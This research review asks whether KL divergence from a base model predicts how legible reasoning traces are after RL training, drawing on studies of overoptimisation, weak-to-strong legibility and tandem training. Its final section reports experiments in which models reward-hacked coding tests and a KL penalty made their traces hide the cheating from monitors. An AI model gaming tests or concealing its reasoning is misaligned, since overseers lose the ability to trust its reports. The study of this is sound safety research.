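Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, a KL of about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to $n=60{,}000$, or 10 nats, and the formula still fit. Few claims about KL have passed a test in which the prediction came before the data. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters also peaked at almost the same KL.

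The relation between KL and reward differed between RL and best-of-$n$. RL needed far more KL for the same improvement, and it also reached a higher KL before the reward began to fall. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between algorithms. They note that some changes to a policy add KL without affecting the reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

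Later work has extended the formulas without removing that limitation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It had half the error of a quadratic in KL when GPT-4 judged the responses. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the number of human-style comparisons, $M$, used to train the reward model. The best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

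$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,\mathrm{KL}\}}$$

so KL beyond about $\log M$ brings no further benefit. This law explained 97–99% of the variation, both for best-of-$n$ and for policy tilting, which shifts probability towards responses with high predicted reward. The constants that link KL to reward under RL still have to come from RL runs.

### What a legibility study would have to reproduce

The forgetting and reward studies both measured their outcomes without using KL. A legibility study likewise needs a reader whose score doesn't depend on the base model's probabilities. Jiao and colleagues' token-prediction test wouldn't qualify because it measures surprisal, which is already part of KL, so its scores would correlate with KL even if no person could tell the traces apart.

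A test of what KL predicts also needs many separate training runs with a wide range of KL, including some whose traces become hard to read. Checkpoints from a single run are a poor substitute because KL, trace length and accuracy can all rise during training, so anything else that changes steadily will seem related to KL. The runs should come from several algorithms and tasks, with the outcome plotted against KL as a separate curve for each. If the curves coincide, a given KL value means much the same thing across those algorithms and tasks. If they don't, KL may still be useful for monitoring runs of one kind.

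KL should then be tested against other predictors on the same traces, as it was against weight changes in the image task. The obvious ones to include are surprisal alone, loss of entropy and trace length. If surprisal predicts readers' scores as well as KL does, there is no reason to include KL's entropy term.

An experiment like the labelling one would show whether lowering KL helps readers. Researchers could collect several correct traces for each problem, train one model on the traces closest to the base and another on those furthest from it, and compare readers' scores once both models solve the same share of problems. The two models' traces would also have to match in length, since long traces are harder to follow regardless of their KL.

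Researchers can measure KL and legibility on the same traces, so they can check whether the high-KL traces within a run are the ones that readers fail to follow. This makes KL easier to test here than in the study of forgetting, where KL on a new task had to predict performance on different tasks.

The hardest condition to meet is predicting readers' scores before testing the readers. Researchers would fit the curve to runs with low KL, then use it to predict scores at higher KL. A curve fitted only to fairly readable traces might miss the point at which readers can no longer follow the reasoning, which is what a developer would most want to learn from KL.

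## Does KL track how well a reader can follow the reasoning?

A literature search found no study that tests this directly by plotting KL from the base model against the scores of human readers, or of an independent model, over the checkpoints of a training run. Researchers have several ways to measure legibility without KL, and two sets of RLVR experiments come close to relating KL to legibility. In the closer set, the base model's surprisal poorly predicted how well it could share the work with the trained model, but a rough estimate of KL at least moved in the expected direction.

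### Asking for a rating

The simplest test is to have people read traces and score them. In *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision* (2025), two specialists read 100 samples of each kind of reasoning text and scored each sample from 0 (incoherent) to 5 (fluent and easy to follow), whether or not the answer was right. This is slow with long traces. At 250 words a minute, 10,000 tokens take about half an hour to read, so 100 traces from each of 30 checkpoints would take each reader 1,500 hours.

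Many researchers use a language model as the rater instead. *ReFIne* (2025) uses the reasoning model QwQ-32B to decide which of two traces for the same problem is easier to follow. In *CLORE* (2026), three commercial models estimate the percentage of a trace that is illegible or irrelevant, and the score is the average of their estimates. That score doesn't distinguish garbled text from a clear digression, which matters for KL because a clear digression, unlike garbled text, can be probable under the base model.

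Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score reasoning traces from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the person who wrote the prompt could follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the answer. For a question asking for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with shorter sides of 3 and 4, if the model writes only that it must compute the square root of 25, the trace gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage. A complete derivation in German gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage if the question was in English.

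The rater, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was tested on good traces that had been deliberately damaged. Encoding the text, replacing words with nonsense or switching language every few words lowered legibility scores to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. This suggests the rater can detect severe damage, but it doesn't show that its scores would match people's for milder damage, which is probably more common in practice.

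Emmons and colleagues then rated correct solutions to hard problems by five reasoning models. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with DeepSeek-R1 at 99.2%. When they used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the rater, Qwen3's score dropped to 93.6%, a bigger change than the original gap between any two models. Scores this close to the maximum leave almost no variation for KL to predict. A test of KL would need traces that are harder to read, or a reader who has more trouble following them.

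### Finishing a strong model's work

A researcher can check whether a reader can use the trace, rather than asking for an opinion. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models the first part of a strong model's trace and had them finish the problem. The weak models were Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B. If a trace shows its working, each further step should help them.

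Their main measure, first-order transfer utility, is the weak models' average accuracy over all the lengths at which the trace was cut:

$$U=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}a(x)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the accuracy after reading the first $x$ per cent of the steps, and $X$ is the set of percentages tested. Suppose weak models solve 20% of problems before reading any steps and all of them after reading the full trace. If accuracy climbs steadily, $U$ is 60%. If it stays at 20% until the last tenth of the trace and then jumps to 100%, $U$ is 28%.

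A trace that gave away the answer in its first line would score very well without explaining anything. Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a second measure of how evenly the moments of first success are spread through the traces. They also recalculated the main measure using only the part of each trace before the correct answer appears. The models ranked similarly, with an average correlation of 0.84.

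The study covered 84,396 traces from 12 open-weight models on competition mathematics, graduate science questions and logic puzzles from law school admissions tests. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of the 12 for transfer utility. Accuracy and transfer utility had a rank correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after controlling for trace length.

This tendency has large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for transfer utility, while Magistral-Small ranked seventh for accuracy and last for transfer utility. The result also depends on how one groups the data, since the published overall rankings of the 12 models give a correlation of only −0.17.

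Length had a stronger relation with transfer utility, at +0.68, so longer traces tended to help the weak models more. Total KL also tends to grow with length, so across models like these it could rise with transfer utility even if KL had no effect on readers. The hypothesis predicts that it would fall. Measuring KL per token would avoid the most obvious part of this problem.

The rankings depended little on which weak model read the traces. Those from Phi and Llama had a correlation of 0.90, and a 7-billion-parameter model gave similar results. Transfer utility was also somewhat useful for catching mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues used weak models as monitors to judge whether traces were correct, including some in which a larger model had planted an error. On mathematics, the monitor's alarms were more often right for models with higher transfer utility. The correlation was 0.90 for planted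 errors and 0.87 for natural ones, though controlling for length reduced the correlation for natural errors to 0.48. On the science questions, no positive relation remained after controlling for length. The researchers attribute this to the weak models' lack of scientific knowledge, which may leave a monitor able to follow an argument but unable to check its facts.

A trace can be rated highly legible and still have low transfer utility, meaning that it gives weaker models little help. GPT-OSS-120B's traces scored 99.7% for legibility with Emmons and colleagues' rater, yet they helped weak models less than almost any other model's traces did. The legibility and transfer studies used partly different problems, but they also measured different things. A capable model can rate every sentence as clear in a trace that moves too fast for a small model to follow. KL could therefore track one kind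 of legibility but not the other.

Roytburg and colleagues don't report KL. Accuracy can't replace it, because their 12 models differ in size, base model and training, all of which can affect accuracy without indicating how far a model has moved from its own base. Transfer utility would still be a good outcome measure for a test of KL, because it doesn't depend on the base model's probabilities. But the study had no human readers, so transfer utility would need to be compared with results from people.

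### Guessing the answer without seeing the question

Sullivan and Koller used a similar test to compare RLVR with SFT. They started from three small models that had only been pretrained: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained each one on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, either with DAPO or by imitating the dataset's worked solutions. They repeated each combination with five random seeds, for a total of 30 runs.

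They cut each trace at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through, and gave the pieces to the three instruction-tuned readers without the question, which stopped the readers from solving the problem on their own. At each cut, they compared how often the readers guessed the final answers of RLVR traces and SFT traces. They summarised the ten comparisons as the area between the RLVR and SFT curves. In the table, a negative value means that RLVR traces were harder to follow than SFT traces.

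| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the base model | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after SFT | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to outside readers, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility to outside readers, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Legibility to the other runs, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Legibility to the other runs, similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

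RLVR traces were less legible than SFT traces for Llama and Gemma, but not for Qwen. The gap remained when Sullivan and Koller chose checkpoints with similar accuracy, so the SFT models' better arithmetic does not fully explain it. They also checked that the models were using their traces by swapping a trace for one of similar length from another problem, which lowered the model's probability for its original answer.

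Their explanation is that language drifts when a model has to learn something new. The untrained Qwen could already solve most of the problems, but after answering it often went on to invent another question. Its last answer was right 20% of the time, and its first answer was right another 41% of the time, which together make the 61% in the table. Only the last answer counted in training, so roughly two-thirds of Qwen's improvement could come from learning to stop. This is sharpening, whereas Llama and Gemma had to find solutions they had rarely produced before.

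The pattern fits this explanation, but it comes from three models, and Qwen was also by far the most accurate. Competent solutions may simply be easier to follow. Matching RLVR and SFT checkpoints within each model does not remove the difference in accuracy between models.

A larger problem with using these results as evidence about KL is that they compare RLVR with SFT, not with the base model. SFT taught the models to copy clear worked solutions, which may have made their traces more legible than the base model's. RLVR traces could then be less legible than SFT traces even if RLVR had not made them any harder to read. KL from the base model measures change since the start of training, and the experiment does not show whether legibility fell over that period.

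Some of the traces also contain errors that would mislead a model more than a person. In one problem, Siobhan has two fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25. The RLVR-trained Llama writes this as "2 - 25 = 23". Most people would see that the subtraction is reversed, but a small model might compute −23 and guess wrongly. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that none of their traces became as illegible as some from frontier models.

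In the last two rows of the table, the readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same training method. For Llama and Gemma, RLVR runs followed each other's traces less well than SFT runs did. Sullivan and Koller infer that each RLVR run drifted in its own direction. The SFT runs may also have been unusually good at following one another because they had all learned to copy the same solutions.

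KL from the base cannot show whether training runs have drifted apart from each other. Suppose the base gives two wordings equal probability. One run uses the first wording 99% of the time, and another uses the second 99% of the time. Each run has a KL of 0.64 nats from the base, but the KL between the runs is 4.5 nats. A developer who wants to use one run's model to monitor another's would need to compare the two models directly.

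Sullivan and Koller used legibility as a proxy for KL, so they did not test the link between the two. Estimating KL from samples would have taken little compute. Traces were limited to 256 tokens and the validation set had 128 problems, so one trace per problem from all 30 runs comes to less than a million tokens. Their code is public, so someone else could add the measurement. If KL tracks legibility, runs with higher KL should have less legible traces, even among runs of the same model.

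Anyone who tries this should leave out the token that ends the response. If the base model would stop there with probability 0.2 and the trained model almost always stops, that token alone adds about 1.6 nats. Much of Qwen's KL could come from this token even if the wording of its reasoning stayed the same.

### Writing a solution together

Jiao and colleagues tried to train a model to get better at mathematics while remaining easy for its original version to work with. They made two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned base model. They trained one copy, the senior, and kept the other, the junior, frozen.

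In their method, Tandem RLVR, the two copies write each training response together. At each new word, a coin flip decides which copy writes next. Long formulas may contain no word boundary, so the program also flips the coin after 32 tokens without one. A checker marks the finished response as right or wrong, and GRPO updates the senior on the tokens it wrote. If the senior adopts a style that the junior cannot continue, more of their joint solutions should fail, so training should discourage that style.

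The researchers rejected longer turns because the senior could exploit them. If the turn ended with each paragraph, for example, the senior could stay in control by never starting a new one, whereas it is much harder to write fluently without starting a new word.

For comparison, they trained the same base model with ordinary GRPO and with two strengths of KL penalty towards the base. They tested all the models on 1,064 competition-level problems from four collections, counting a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts was right. In the handoff test, the trained model and the base alternated at every paragraph break. The retention column below gives accuracy with handoffs as a percentage of the trained model's accuracy on its own.

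| Training | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with handoffs | Retention | Base's surprisal per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, best checkpoint | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% | 0.129 nats |
| GRPO, same step as tandem | 53.1% | 50.6% | 95.2% | 0.114 nats |
| GRPO with KL penalty, $\beta=0.001$ | 55.2% | 52.1% | 94.3% | 0.131 nats |
| GRPO with KL penalty, $\beta=0.1$ | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% | 0.114 nats |
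| Tandem RLVR | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% | 0.118 nats |

Standard errors are around 2 points for the accuracies and 0.002 or 0.003 nats for the surprisals. Tandem training was about as accurate as GRPO alone and lost almost no accuracy with handoffs. In paired tests on three of the four collections, it beat GRPO by 1.9 points in the handoff test (one-sided $p = 0.01$). The lead was smaller when the two models switched at random paragraph breaks instead of at every one.

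The weaker KL penalty, at the usual default strength, made no clear difference to anything in the table. The stronger one lowered the base model's surprisal from 0.129 to 0.114 nats, but it also lowered accuracy by more than 5 points. Stopping plain GRPO at step 120, the step of the chosen tandem checkpoint, gave the same surprisal with an accuracy of 53.1%, against 50.2% with the strong penalty. That 3-point difference is about as large as its standard error, so it may be chance. Still, this experiment gives no evidence that a strong penalty keeps traces predictable better than shorter training does.

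Both penalties used k3 in the loss, which hardly distinguishes an unusual word from a bizarre one. A penalty with k1 in the reward might have done better or worse.

### Surprisal and usefulness come apart

Models with similar surprisal under the base retained different shares of their accuracy with handoffs, which suggests that the base's surprisal doesn't measure how well the base can use a trace. GRPO at step 120 had a surprisal of 0.114 nats and tandem training had 0.118, a difference small enough to be noise. But GRPO retained 95.2% of its accuracy, and the tandem model retained 99.8%. The strong-penalty model, also at 0.114 nats, retained 98.0%.

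Across all five models, the correlation between surprisal and retention is −0.62. It is negative, as one would expect if surprising traces were harder to use, but with only five models its size would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant. The retention figures are also uncertain because they come from small differences in accuracy. With handoffs, GRPO at step 120 lost 2.5 points and the tandem model lost 0.1.

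The mismatch between predictability and handoff results was clearest on the AIME problems. Traces from GRPO's best checkpoint and the tandem model were equally predictable to the base model, at 0.147 nats each, but the tandem model had its biggest lead in the handoff test there, 6.6 points when the models had eight attempts at each problem. AIME supplied only 90 problems, so that lead amounts to about six of them.

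Jiao and colleagues call the surprisal column "junior legibility", but the base model's surprisal is already part of KL, so it cannot be independent evidence that KL tracks legibility. Harmless changes can also raise surprisal, including the headings and bold labels that GRPO over-produced in these runs. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) likewise describes surprisal as a measure of readability with limited validity, despite its link with reading effort.

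The handoff test avoids this circularity because it measures whether the two models solve the problem together. But its result also depends on how well the trained model continues the base's text. GRPO trained its model to continue only its own text, whereas the tandem model trained on text that was half the base's. Some of the tandem model's advantage may therefore come from being better at continuing the base's text, not from writing more legible steps. A test in which the trained model writes the first half of a solution and the base finishes it would separate the two effects.

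Even so, surprisal separated the two models more clearly at some steps than over whole traces. Jiao and colleagues divided a sample of steps into those that make sense in isolation and those that depend on earlier text, such as "So L=3 works." At the start of self-contained steps, GRPO's and the tandem model's text was equally predictable to the base. At the start of context-dependent steps, the base's surprisal was about 0.07 nats lower for the tandem model, more than six times the average difference over whole traces. A separate language model sorted the steps without access to the base's probabilities, and a simple rule based on opening words and final punctuation gave much the same result. Readers have to keep track of the argument to follow context-dependent steps, so surprisal there might be a better measure of legibility than an average over the trace.

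### A rough estimate of KL

Jiao and colleagues did not report KL for the five models in the table, but they measured something close to it for two of them. They took the base model's surprisal at each trace and subtracted the surprisal of the model that wrote it. The average difference would be the k1 estimate of reverse KL, but they sampled the traces with settings that favour likely tokens, so they call it a comparison of likelihoods rather than an exact KL.

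| | Base's surprisal | Writer's own surprisal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, best checkpoint | 0.129 | 0.064 | 0.066 |
| Tandem RLVR | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.030 |

The difference was 54% lower for the tandem model, which also had better retention. It was lower on all four problem sets, including AIME, where the base model's surprisal did not distinguish the two models. This result comes closest to direct support for KL as a measure of usability, and suggests that KL might work in some cases where surprisal alone fails.

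However, the two models were trained differently. Tandem training changed both the practice the model got and its KL, and either could explain the better handoffs. The next step is to calculate the same difference for GRPO at step 120. If that value is clearly higher than the tandem model's, KL ranks the two models correctly even though their surprisal is similar. If the values are close, KL fails in the same way as surprisal.

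About 70% of the reduction came from greater uncertainty in the tandem model's own next-word predictions (the second column), which a reader cannot see in a single trace. The other 30% came from text that was more predictable to the base model.

Certainty might still affect the handoff test. A model that puts most of its probability on a few continuations could do worse when the base model takes the solution in a different direction. KL would then be useful for predicting how well two models work together, but that wouldn't show that it predicts whether a person can follow what one of them wrote.

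### Change over a training run

There is no full plot of legibility over checkpoints, but the GRPO run provides two points. Between step 120 and its best checkpoint at step 200, the base model's surprisal rose from 0.114 to 0.129 nats and retention fell from 95.2% to 94.3%. Both changes are in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but the drop in retention is less than one percentage point, which is well within the error.

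Surprisal can also fall during RLVR. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) sampled 16 traces per problem and found that the model's responses had lower and lower perplexity under the base model as training went on. It did not test whether readers found the later traces easier to follow. Because a loss of entropy also adds to KL, KL could rise both in this run and in Jiao and colleagues' GRPO run, even though the text became more predictable to the base model in this run and less predictable in theirs.

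KL could also mislead early in training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) studied a reported improvement in monitorability at the start of RLVR, meaning that traces reflected the model's reasoning more faithfully and informatively. It found that the improvement depends strongly on the training data, especially its diversity. Where the improvement occurs, KL and monitorability must both be higher than in the base model. Monitorability is not the same as legibility, but if legibility follows a similar course, it would first rise with KL and only later fall. Two checkpoints with the same legibility could then have very different KL, and a study that began halfway through a run would miss the rise.

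## When is KL high while the reasoning stays readable?

KL from the base often rises because training has made a model's text more predictable, tidier or clearer. These changes are routine, so a high KL alone is weak evidence that a trace has become hard to follow.

### Sharpening

Sharpening can raise KL without making the reasoning less readable, because it concentrates probability on outputs that the base could already produce. Suppose the base solves a problem 10% of the time, and after training the policy writes only the base's correct solutions, in the same proportions as before. Each of those solutions is now ten times as probable, so the KL is $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats for the whole trace. If the base solved the problem once in a thousand attempts, the KL would be 6.9 nats.

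Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether real RLVR output looks like this. They had the base model Qwen2.5-7B and an RLVR-trained version each write 16 responses to each of two AIME 2024 problems, then calculated the perplexity of every response under the base model. The trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so they resembled the responses the base model was most likely to write. Two problems are a small sample, and they plot the perplexities without giving averages.

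In the tandem-training experiments, Jiao and colleagues report that the base model's surprisal on GRPO traces was 0.129 nats per token. This is a perplexity of 1.14, close to the minimum of 1. Their base model was instruction-tuned, though, and their sampling settings favoured likely tokens, which lowers the figure.

Entropy falls at the same time. On problems from the AMC 2023 competition, Yue and colleagues measured an entropy of about 0.47 per token for the base model and 0.22 for the trained model. If the base model's average log-probability per token was at least as high on the trained model's text as on its own, KL could be at most the difference, 0.25 per token, and would come entirely from the trained model's greater certainty.

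Yue and colleagues also took the school arithmetic questions that each model solved less than 5% of the time and manually checked every trace that had reached the right answer. The trained model had at least one valid derivation for 23 of its 25 questions, and the base model for 24 of its 25. They were checking correctness, but they had to follow a derivation to call it valid, so at least some of the trained model's traces must have been readable.

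Rewarding correct answers may favour predictable text. Jiao and colleagues compared correct and incorrect traces for the same problem and found that the base model assigned the correct ones higher probability, though only by 0.005 nats per token. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) links low perplexity to better writing. When RLVR gave more weight to low-perplexity responses, about 3% of the model's test responses had quality problems, versus about 7% under an alternative weighting.

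Forward KL, which is averaged over the base model's outputs, can rise as well. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* found that RLVR output became more predictable to the base model, while the base model's own responses became less likely under the policy as training went on. Forward KL therefore almost certainly rose during these runs.

Some of that rise came from a change of method. The Qwen2.5-Math models solve some problems by writing code and others in prose, and prose steadily replaced code during RLVR. The switch lowered accuracy on one test set where code had worked better, but a reader who can't program would probably find the later traces easier to follow.

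Total KL can be high in long tasks because small changes add up. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) examined an agent on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and found that its individual actions remained plausible under the base model. The paper also sums the log-ratios over a complete run, which gives the k1 estimate of total KL when the trained agent produced the run. If each of 50 actions contributes 2 nats, the total is 100 nats, even if no single action would seem odd to a reader.

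Sullivan and Koller cite evidence that RLVR on unfamiliar tasks can produce behaviour the base model lacked. In such runs, some of the KL may come from new wording rather than from sharpening.

### Learning to stop

The pretrained models in Sullivan and Koller's experiment had to learn to stop after answering. The prompt contained two worked examples, and at first the models continued the pattern with new questions until they reached the token limit.

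Stopping makes a response easier to read by removing irrelevant text, but it raises KL. In the earlier example, where the base stopped with probability 0.2, the end token added 1.6 nats of reverse KL. In a 100-token solution, this raises the average by 0.016 nats per token. If the policy stops with probability 0.999, forward KL at the same position is 5.0 nats, because the policy almost never continues where the base usually does.

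People rarely answer a question and then make up another one, so learning to stop after the answer probably brings a model's output closer to human language while increasing its KL from the base model.

### Formatting

Jiao and colleagues compared how often their trained models and the base used each token. Among the tokens they could interpret, GRPO most increased the use of markup for headings, bold labels and horizontal rules. They left out tokens they could not interpret, so their results would not show whether GRPO had also added strange fragments.

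Formatting can add a lot of KL. If the base model starts a step with a heading 10% of the time and the policy does so 90% of the time, each step adds 1.76 nats, so a solution with 20 steps gains 35 nats from its headings.

Headings may help people navigate a long solution, but the GRPO model also used phrases such as "That is" and "This gives" less often than the base model did. These phrases show how one step leads to the next, so using them less could make an argument harder to follow. KL rises in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from KL alone which change matters.

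Much of this drift was probably unnecessary for solving the problems. The tandem-trained model was about as accurate as the GRPO model, yet for 91% of the tokens whose rates GRPO had changed most, its rates were closer to the base model's.

### Imitating clear text

SFT can move a model far from its base by teaching it to write more clearly. In *Sparse but Critical*, SFT changed far more positions than RLVR and raised divergence throughout the response. Yet in two of Sullivan and Koller's three models, SFT traces were the more legible ones.

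Together, these results suggest that SFT can cause more divergence from the base model than RLVR and still produce more legible traces. This is an inference across studies, because neither measured both divergence and legibility. *Sparse but Critical* compared 32-billion-parameter models on competition mathematics, while Sullivan and Koller used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school arithmetic.

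The forgetting experiments by Chen, Razin and colleagues partly narrow the gap in model size, using instruction-tuned models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Ordinary SFT produced at least 11 times as much forward KL as GRPO in every comparison. These experiments did not test legibility either.

KL after SFT depends largely on how much the training texts differ from what the base model would have written. Clear and garbled explanations could be equally far from the base model, so the size of the KL would not show which kind the model had learned to imitate.

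### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is a common example of a large change that most readers would welcome. Yue and colleagues note that pretrained models often gave unformatted or nonsensical responses when the prompt contained no examples.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured how far instruction tuning and later reasoning training moved 1.5-billion-parameter models in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*. The table's first row compares Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with its purely pretrained base, and the other rows compare reasoning models with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The distilled model was trained on a stronger model's output.

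| Change | News questions | Moral judgements | Continuing a toxic passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained to instruction-tuned | 13.35 | 8.59 | 23.38 |
| Instruction-tuned to GRPO | 8.47 | 19.28 | 345.65 |
| Instruction-tuned to SFT on reasoning traces | 294.32 | 409.57 | 474.24 |
| Instruction-tuned to distilled | 12.27 | 26.59 | 357.40 |

The last two columns use neutral instructions, not meant to provoke bad behaviour. Kini and colleagues sampled responses from the later model in each pair and took the difference between their log-likelihoods under the two models, which is the k1 estimate of reverse KL. The figures are totals for whole responses, in nats if the logarithms are natural.

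A total KL of 13.35 nats would average about 1.3 nats per token over a ten-token answer and 0.13 over a 100-token answer. The news prompt asked for only the exact answer, while the toxicity prompt asked for about 150 words, so differences between the columns partly reflect length. Reasoning models also write a trace before they answer, so KL accumulates over more tokens.

The KL in the last row may reflect more than distillation. Yue and colleagues describe the 7-billion-parameter version of the distilled model as built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If the smaller version also started from a mathematics model, its KL from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct includes differences that existed before distillation. The GRPO row has a similar problem because its model, DeepScaleR, started from the distilled model, which probably explains why the two rows are so close on the toxicity prompts.

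Ordinary instruction tuning can produce as much KL as some reasoning training. On the news questions, it has a higher KL than GRPO and distillation. None of these figures comes with a legibility score.

### Changing language

A trace that switches to Chinese after an English prompt can have high KL and still be clear to someone who reads Chinese. Jiao and colleagues cite evidence that RLVR can cause this switching in bilingual models.

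If the base model assigns a probability of 0.001 to switching to Chinese at some point, and the policy always switches there, that position adds 6.9 nats. The tokens that follow may add very little, because the base model also assigns high probability to Chinese after Chinese text. Over a 10,000-token trace, the switch raises the average by only 0.0007 nats per token. A policy that switched 100 times, adding 6.9 nats each time, would raise the average by 0.07 nats per token, and a bilingual reader might still follow everything.

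Someone who reads only English could not follow the trace after the first language switch, even though that switch barely changes the average KL. Legibility here depends on which languages the reader knows, which has no effect on KL. KL depends on the prompt and the base model, so the same Chinese trace would probably have much lower KL if the question had been in Chinese.

A simple check is to translate the trace into English. If the translation makes sense, the language was the main obstacle. Translation is unlikely to help with a fragment like "Ear illusions", which is already in English.

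### KL as an alarm

Despite these examples, one could still argue that KL works as a warning that a model has changed, and that people could then read the traces to find out how. KL is zero only if two models have the same output distribution, so any change in how a model writes raises it above zero, at least on the prompts where the change occurs. Kini and colleagues recommend reporting KL as a warning signal for changes in behaviour, because the models with the largest KL tended to show the sharpest declines in trustworthiness.

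But every useful training run changes the model, so an alarm based on KL needs a threshold. On Kini and colleagues' news questions, a threshold of 13 nats would flag instruction tuning but not GRPO or distillation. On the moral questions, it would pass instruction tuning and flag the other three. On the toxicity prompts, it would flag all four. Developers would need a separate threshold for each type of prompt, and they would have to check each one against readers' judgments.

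*Sparse but Critical* found that only about 5% of DAPO's first choices at appreciably changed positions had a probability below 0.01 under the base. If only those tokens can be strange, an alarm that goes off at every changed position will be false at least 95% of the time. This is a rough estimate for individual tokens, because the 0.01 cut-off is arbitrary and a passage can be confusing even if each of its words is plausible. Still, most of these alarms would flag wording that the base might well have used.

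Nobody appears to have measured the false-alarm rate of a KL alarm for complete checkpoints, but it could be high even if the alarm rarely misses a checkpoint with unreadable traces. Suppose 50 of 1,000 checkpoints have unreadable traces and the alarm detects 45 of them. If it also goes off for half of the 950 readable checkpoints, fewer than one in ten of the 520 alarms will be correct. For about half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate among readable checkpoints would have to fall to around 5%.

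Developers could reduce false alarms by excluding known harmless causes of high KL. They could count only the rise in surprisal, leave out markup and the token that ends the response, and detect changes of language separately. They could also measure KL from an instruction-tuned model whose traces people already find readable. Each correction makes the alarm depend less on KL from the base model and more on other evidence about the text.

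A direct check may be simpler. A language model could rate a random sample of 300 traces of 10,000 tokens from each checkpoint. That is 3 million tokens, usually a small fraction of what a large training run generates. Log-ratios would then be more useful for choosing which passages people should read than for deciding whether a checkpoint is safe to ignore. Someone would lose a few minutes if a chosen passage turned out to be readable, and the developers might still find problems in the random sample that don't show up in the log-ratios.

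## When is KL low while the reasoning is obscure or misleading?

A low KL means that the policy assigns probabilities to the next token much as the base model would after the same text. The trace can still leave out a crucial step, use a familiar word in a new sense, or continue in an odd style that the base model also predicts because it appears earlier in the trace. In one set of experiments, a KL penalty seems to have made traces misleading.

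### Honest-sounding traces from models that cheat

In June 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom published *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness* for the UK AI Security Institute. They trained open-weight models on programming problems so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them at the start. The coding environments contained three flaws that let a program pass the tests without solving the problem. In the instructions, the researchers described the flaws and asked the model not to use them. Since the reward depended on passing the tests, cheating was the only practical way to get a high reward.

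The models learned to cheat whether they were trained with DAPO alone or with an added reverse KL penalty. Another language model then compared each trace with the code that followed and labeled the trace unfaithful if the two did not match, for example if the trace described honest work but the code contained a cheat.

With Olmo-3-32B, traces were less faithful with the penalty for all three random seeds. Without it, they generally described the cheating. In a single-seed comparison with Qwen-2.5-32B, about 70% of traces were unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. These traces were misleading because they read like ordinary attempts to solve the problem, so they would probably have passed a legibility test.

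The researchers also measured KL separately on the reasoning and the code in two runs with the penalty, one of which had an extra reward for faithful traces. KL on the reasoning tokens was much lower in the run without this reward, where the traces were unfaithful, so anyone who took low KL as a good sign would have preferred the misleading traces. However, the extra reward encouraged the model to write things to which the reference model assigned low probability. The comparison shows that honesty raised KL in this setting, but not how well KL would predict faithfulness elsewhere.

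### An unintended reward on the trace

UK AISI interprets the result using a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). The framework splits the reward into one part that depends on the output and another that depends on the trace. The two parts conflict if a high-scoring trace cannot describe the computation needed for a high-scoring output. The framework predicts that training will make traces obscure or unfaithful when the parts conflict.

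The KL penalty acted as an unintended reward on the content of the traces in these runs, because it subtracts $\beta$ times each token's log-ratio from the reward. The reference model presumably seldom writes out a plan to cheat, especially when told not to, so a trace that describes cheating loses more reward than one that describes honest work. The reward for passing the tests is the same for both.

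This would explain how a weak penalty could have such a large effect. With $\beta$ at 0.02, it made up only about 2–3% of the total loss. Suppose that describing the cheat adds 20 nats to a trace's log-ratio, which costs 0.4 in the plain penalised objective. A successful cheat earned 4, so the penalty is far too small to stop the cheating. But a model that can cheat without describing it keeps the 4 and saves the 0.4. When the researchers subtracted 0.5 for an unfaithful trace, the traces became faithful, as this arithmetic would suggest. (DAPO rescales rewards within each group of responses, so the real trade-off is less simple.)

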